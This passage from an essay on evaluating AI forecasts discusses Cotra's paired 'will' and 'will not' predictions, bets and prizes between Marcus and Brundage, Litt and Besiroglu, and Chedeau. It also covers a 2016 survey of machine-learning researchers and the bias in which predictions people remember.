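An AI that can do the harder task in a pair can presumably do the easier one too. Cotra's odds therefore imply three probabilities for each area:

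P(both tasks) = 20%

P(easier task only) = 80% − 20% = 60%

P(neither task) = 100% − 80% = 20%

Over five areas, she should expect the middle result three times and each of the others once. The year would end that way if the four-minute video arrived as she expected, the maths paper counted and nothing else changed. That would match her odds very well, but five areas are too few to say much about calibration, and a general speed-up in AI would affect all of them at once.

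By August, Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She would clearly have expected too little of AI if it also completed several of the harder tasks by December, and too much if it failed at most of the easier ones.

A single "will not" prediction can reveal only the first kind of error. The prediction that AI won't organize a wedding this year is right whether AI can do everything except the seating plan or can't even order a cake. A forecaster could keep a perfect record by always choosing extremely hard tasks. This strategy fails if the forecaster must also name an easier task that AI will do, provided the two tasks are reasonably close in difficulty.

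Two predictions can also be too close together. Cotra decided she had made this mistake with video, because most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film may lie in making four coherent minutes. If so, AI would tend to succeed or fail at both, and the second prediction would add little.

Cotra made four much bolder "will not" predictions at the same time. She gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research during 2026, 5% to an AI that beats the leading human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. None of these appears to have happened by early December. They would be such enormous changes that we learn little about AI's current limits from their absence.

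In her numerical forecasts for 2025, she overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark in her survey but badly underestimated revenue. She expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

For 2026, she predicted the length of programming task that the best model could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, and her median forecast for December was 24 hours. Within about two months, Planned Obsolescence (2026) described her software forecasts as "much too conservative".

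### Bets and prizes with written terms

A bet gives forecasters a reason to settle the wording in advance. Marcus and Brundage agreed theirs in December 2024, and it runs to the end of 2027. Of its ten tasks, they expect an ordinary adult to be able to do four, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require expert skill, and the other four would stretch the most capable people:

- writing Pulitzer-quality books
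- writing Oscar-quality screenplays
- making Nobel-quality discoveries
- translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, so even if it does all six of the easier ones, it will need two of the hardest four. The terms try to prevent a win or loss on a technicality. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if it would be feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Brundage cannot win with ten unrelated specialist systems, though the terms allow some tailoring.

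One task is to learn the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours and to solve original puzzles in it. The results from *Earthborne Rangers* and ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI is getting closer, but two tests are too few to show that it can do this with almost any game. The games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues argue in NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* that most of AI's famous victories came from systems tuned to one game, which can fail after a small change to the rules or graphics. That is a fair description of programs like AlphaZero, but it fits the general models that made progress in 2026 less well.

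In September 2026, Marcus, who stands to win the bet, put the number of completed tasks at "approximately zero". The judges have not ruled. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual collection of forecasts and their outcomes, rated AI slightly higher, as perhaps able to pass the reading-comprehension task at the end of 2025. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that figure is now nearly two years old.

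The judges may find it hard to apply the condition "little or no human involvement", which covers the books, screenplays and discoveries. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the AI for months. If the judges decide that this was more than a little human involvement, the proof wouldn't count as a discovery under the terms of the bet.

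In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* within five years, at a cost of at most $100,000 each. Litt gave 3-to-1 odds, so the bet made financial sense for him only if he was more than 75% confident that AI would fail. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt had conceded by August 2026, more than three years before the deadline.

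This bet is one of the clearest cases of a confident prediction about what AI will not do turning out wrong, because its terms specified a field, a standard, a price and a date, and the loser is an expert in the subject. The result also suggests that Cotra's harder maths task was achievable in 2026, although her version required the AI to write the paper from scratch.

The programmer Christopher Chedeau has offered a $10,000 prize for an AI that finishes *Gambonanza*, a turn-based game inspired by chess. Chedeau beat it in about two hours on a first casual attempt. The AI must work from the picture on the screen and use a mouse, with no help from people once the game starts. It may search the web and write programs, but it must work out its own strategy without looking up advice on how to beat the game. Its developers may not build in anything specific to the game. If guides to *Gambonanza*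 get into training data, Chedeau may switch to a similar game.

No one appears to have claimed the prize by early December. This doesn't confirm any prediction, since the offer has no deadline and Chedeau gave no probability. It may only mean that few people have tried. GPT-6 Astra's completion of *Portal* suggests that a serious attempt might succeed.

The prize requires only one win, and the rules set no limit on attempts, so an AI that nearly always lost could eventually collect it. Winning the prize would therefore show that an AI can finish the game, but not that it plays as well as Chedeau, who says a good player can win every time.

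### What AI researchers expected in games

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked small groups of these researchers when AI would reach various milestones, including several in games.

The median researcher gave AI an even chance, within about six years, of beating the best *StarCraft II* players at least half the time using only video of the screen. AlphaStar reached grandmaster rank after three years, but it received information directly from the game rather than from video, so it did not meet the exact terms. The median forecast for beating professional testers at all Atari games was about nine years. After four years, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score on each of 57 games, which came close to meeting the terms.

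The researchers considered a harder Go task than the one AlphaGo had just completed: beating the best players after practicing on only as many games as those players have played. They gave even odds that a program would do this within about 18 years. No program is known to have done it.

The researchers were therefore somewhat too cautious about when AI would play these games well. They were not confidently wrong, because a median is the date by which they thought success was as likely as failure. Even if the forecasts were perfect, about half of the milestones would arrive early.

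Small changes in wording also had a large effect on the answers. Researchers' median estimate was 44 years for machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 121 years when the question was about every *occupation*. Part of the gap may have come from earlier questions, since the group asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular ones and may have felt that "all occupations" had to come later.

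### Which predictions people remember

Most of the predictions for 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated AI. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. The collection notes a bias, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive.

Someone who collects only failed "will not" predictions will conclude that people underrate AI, because these predictions fail only when AI does more than the forecaster expected. Collecting only failed promises leads to the opposite conclusion, and both lists can be accurate.

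People also have more reason to remember failed predictions, because a confident claim that AI couldn't do something it now does every day makes a good story. Hardly anyone returns to a correct prediction, such as that AI wouldn't run a wedding. The GPT-4 thread is useful because it kept the correct, mistaken and untestable answers together, though only some of the people who answered came back to score their predictions.

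The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had named this one in advance for decades. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it in 2035. That was a large error, but an estimate of 2035 does not mean they were very confident that a proof in 2026 was impossible.

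Forecasters also choose tasks that they can describe clearly. Cotra notes that she picked hers partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Her record may therefore make progress look faster than it is in work where nobody can define success.

A vaguer prediction is safer, but it can still be wrong. In a 2023 forecast for 2025, Jessica Taylor chose a small word puzzle, a 20-word sequence with certain words repeated two or three times in a row. Taylor would not have been surprised if AI solved that exact puzzle, but thought that something similar and easy for people would probably remain unsolved. Taylor later judged this prediction false and admitted underestimating progress.

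The prediction market question *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* concerns a similar prediction, that AI will still fail at some simple reasoning task at the end of 2026. Traders gave this a 64% chance in September 2025. One such task among thousands of possible ones would be enough, so the prediction could come true even if AI had solved every task that anyone named in advance.

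In chess, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it, and most people who know the rule can spot a violation. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave only a 40% chance that AI would be able to spot violations very reliably from video by the end of 2026. They otherwise expect rapid progress, so their doubt about such a simple task is more informative than a sceptic's would be.

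Gathering predictions before anyone knows the outcomes would help reduce the bias in all these records. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* suggests a program that collects all testable forecasts from about 100 prominent commentators and scores them automatically. Survey researchers could also ask hundreds of people Yudkowsky's question at the same time and follow up two years later with everyone who answered, including those who turned out to be right.
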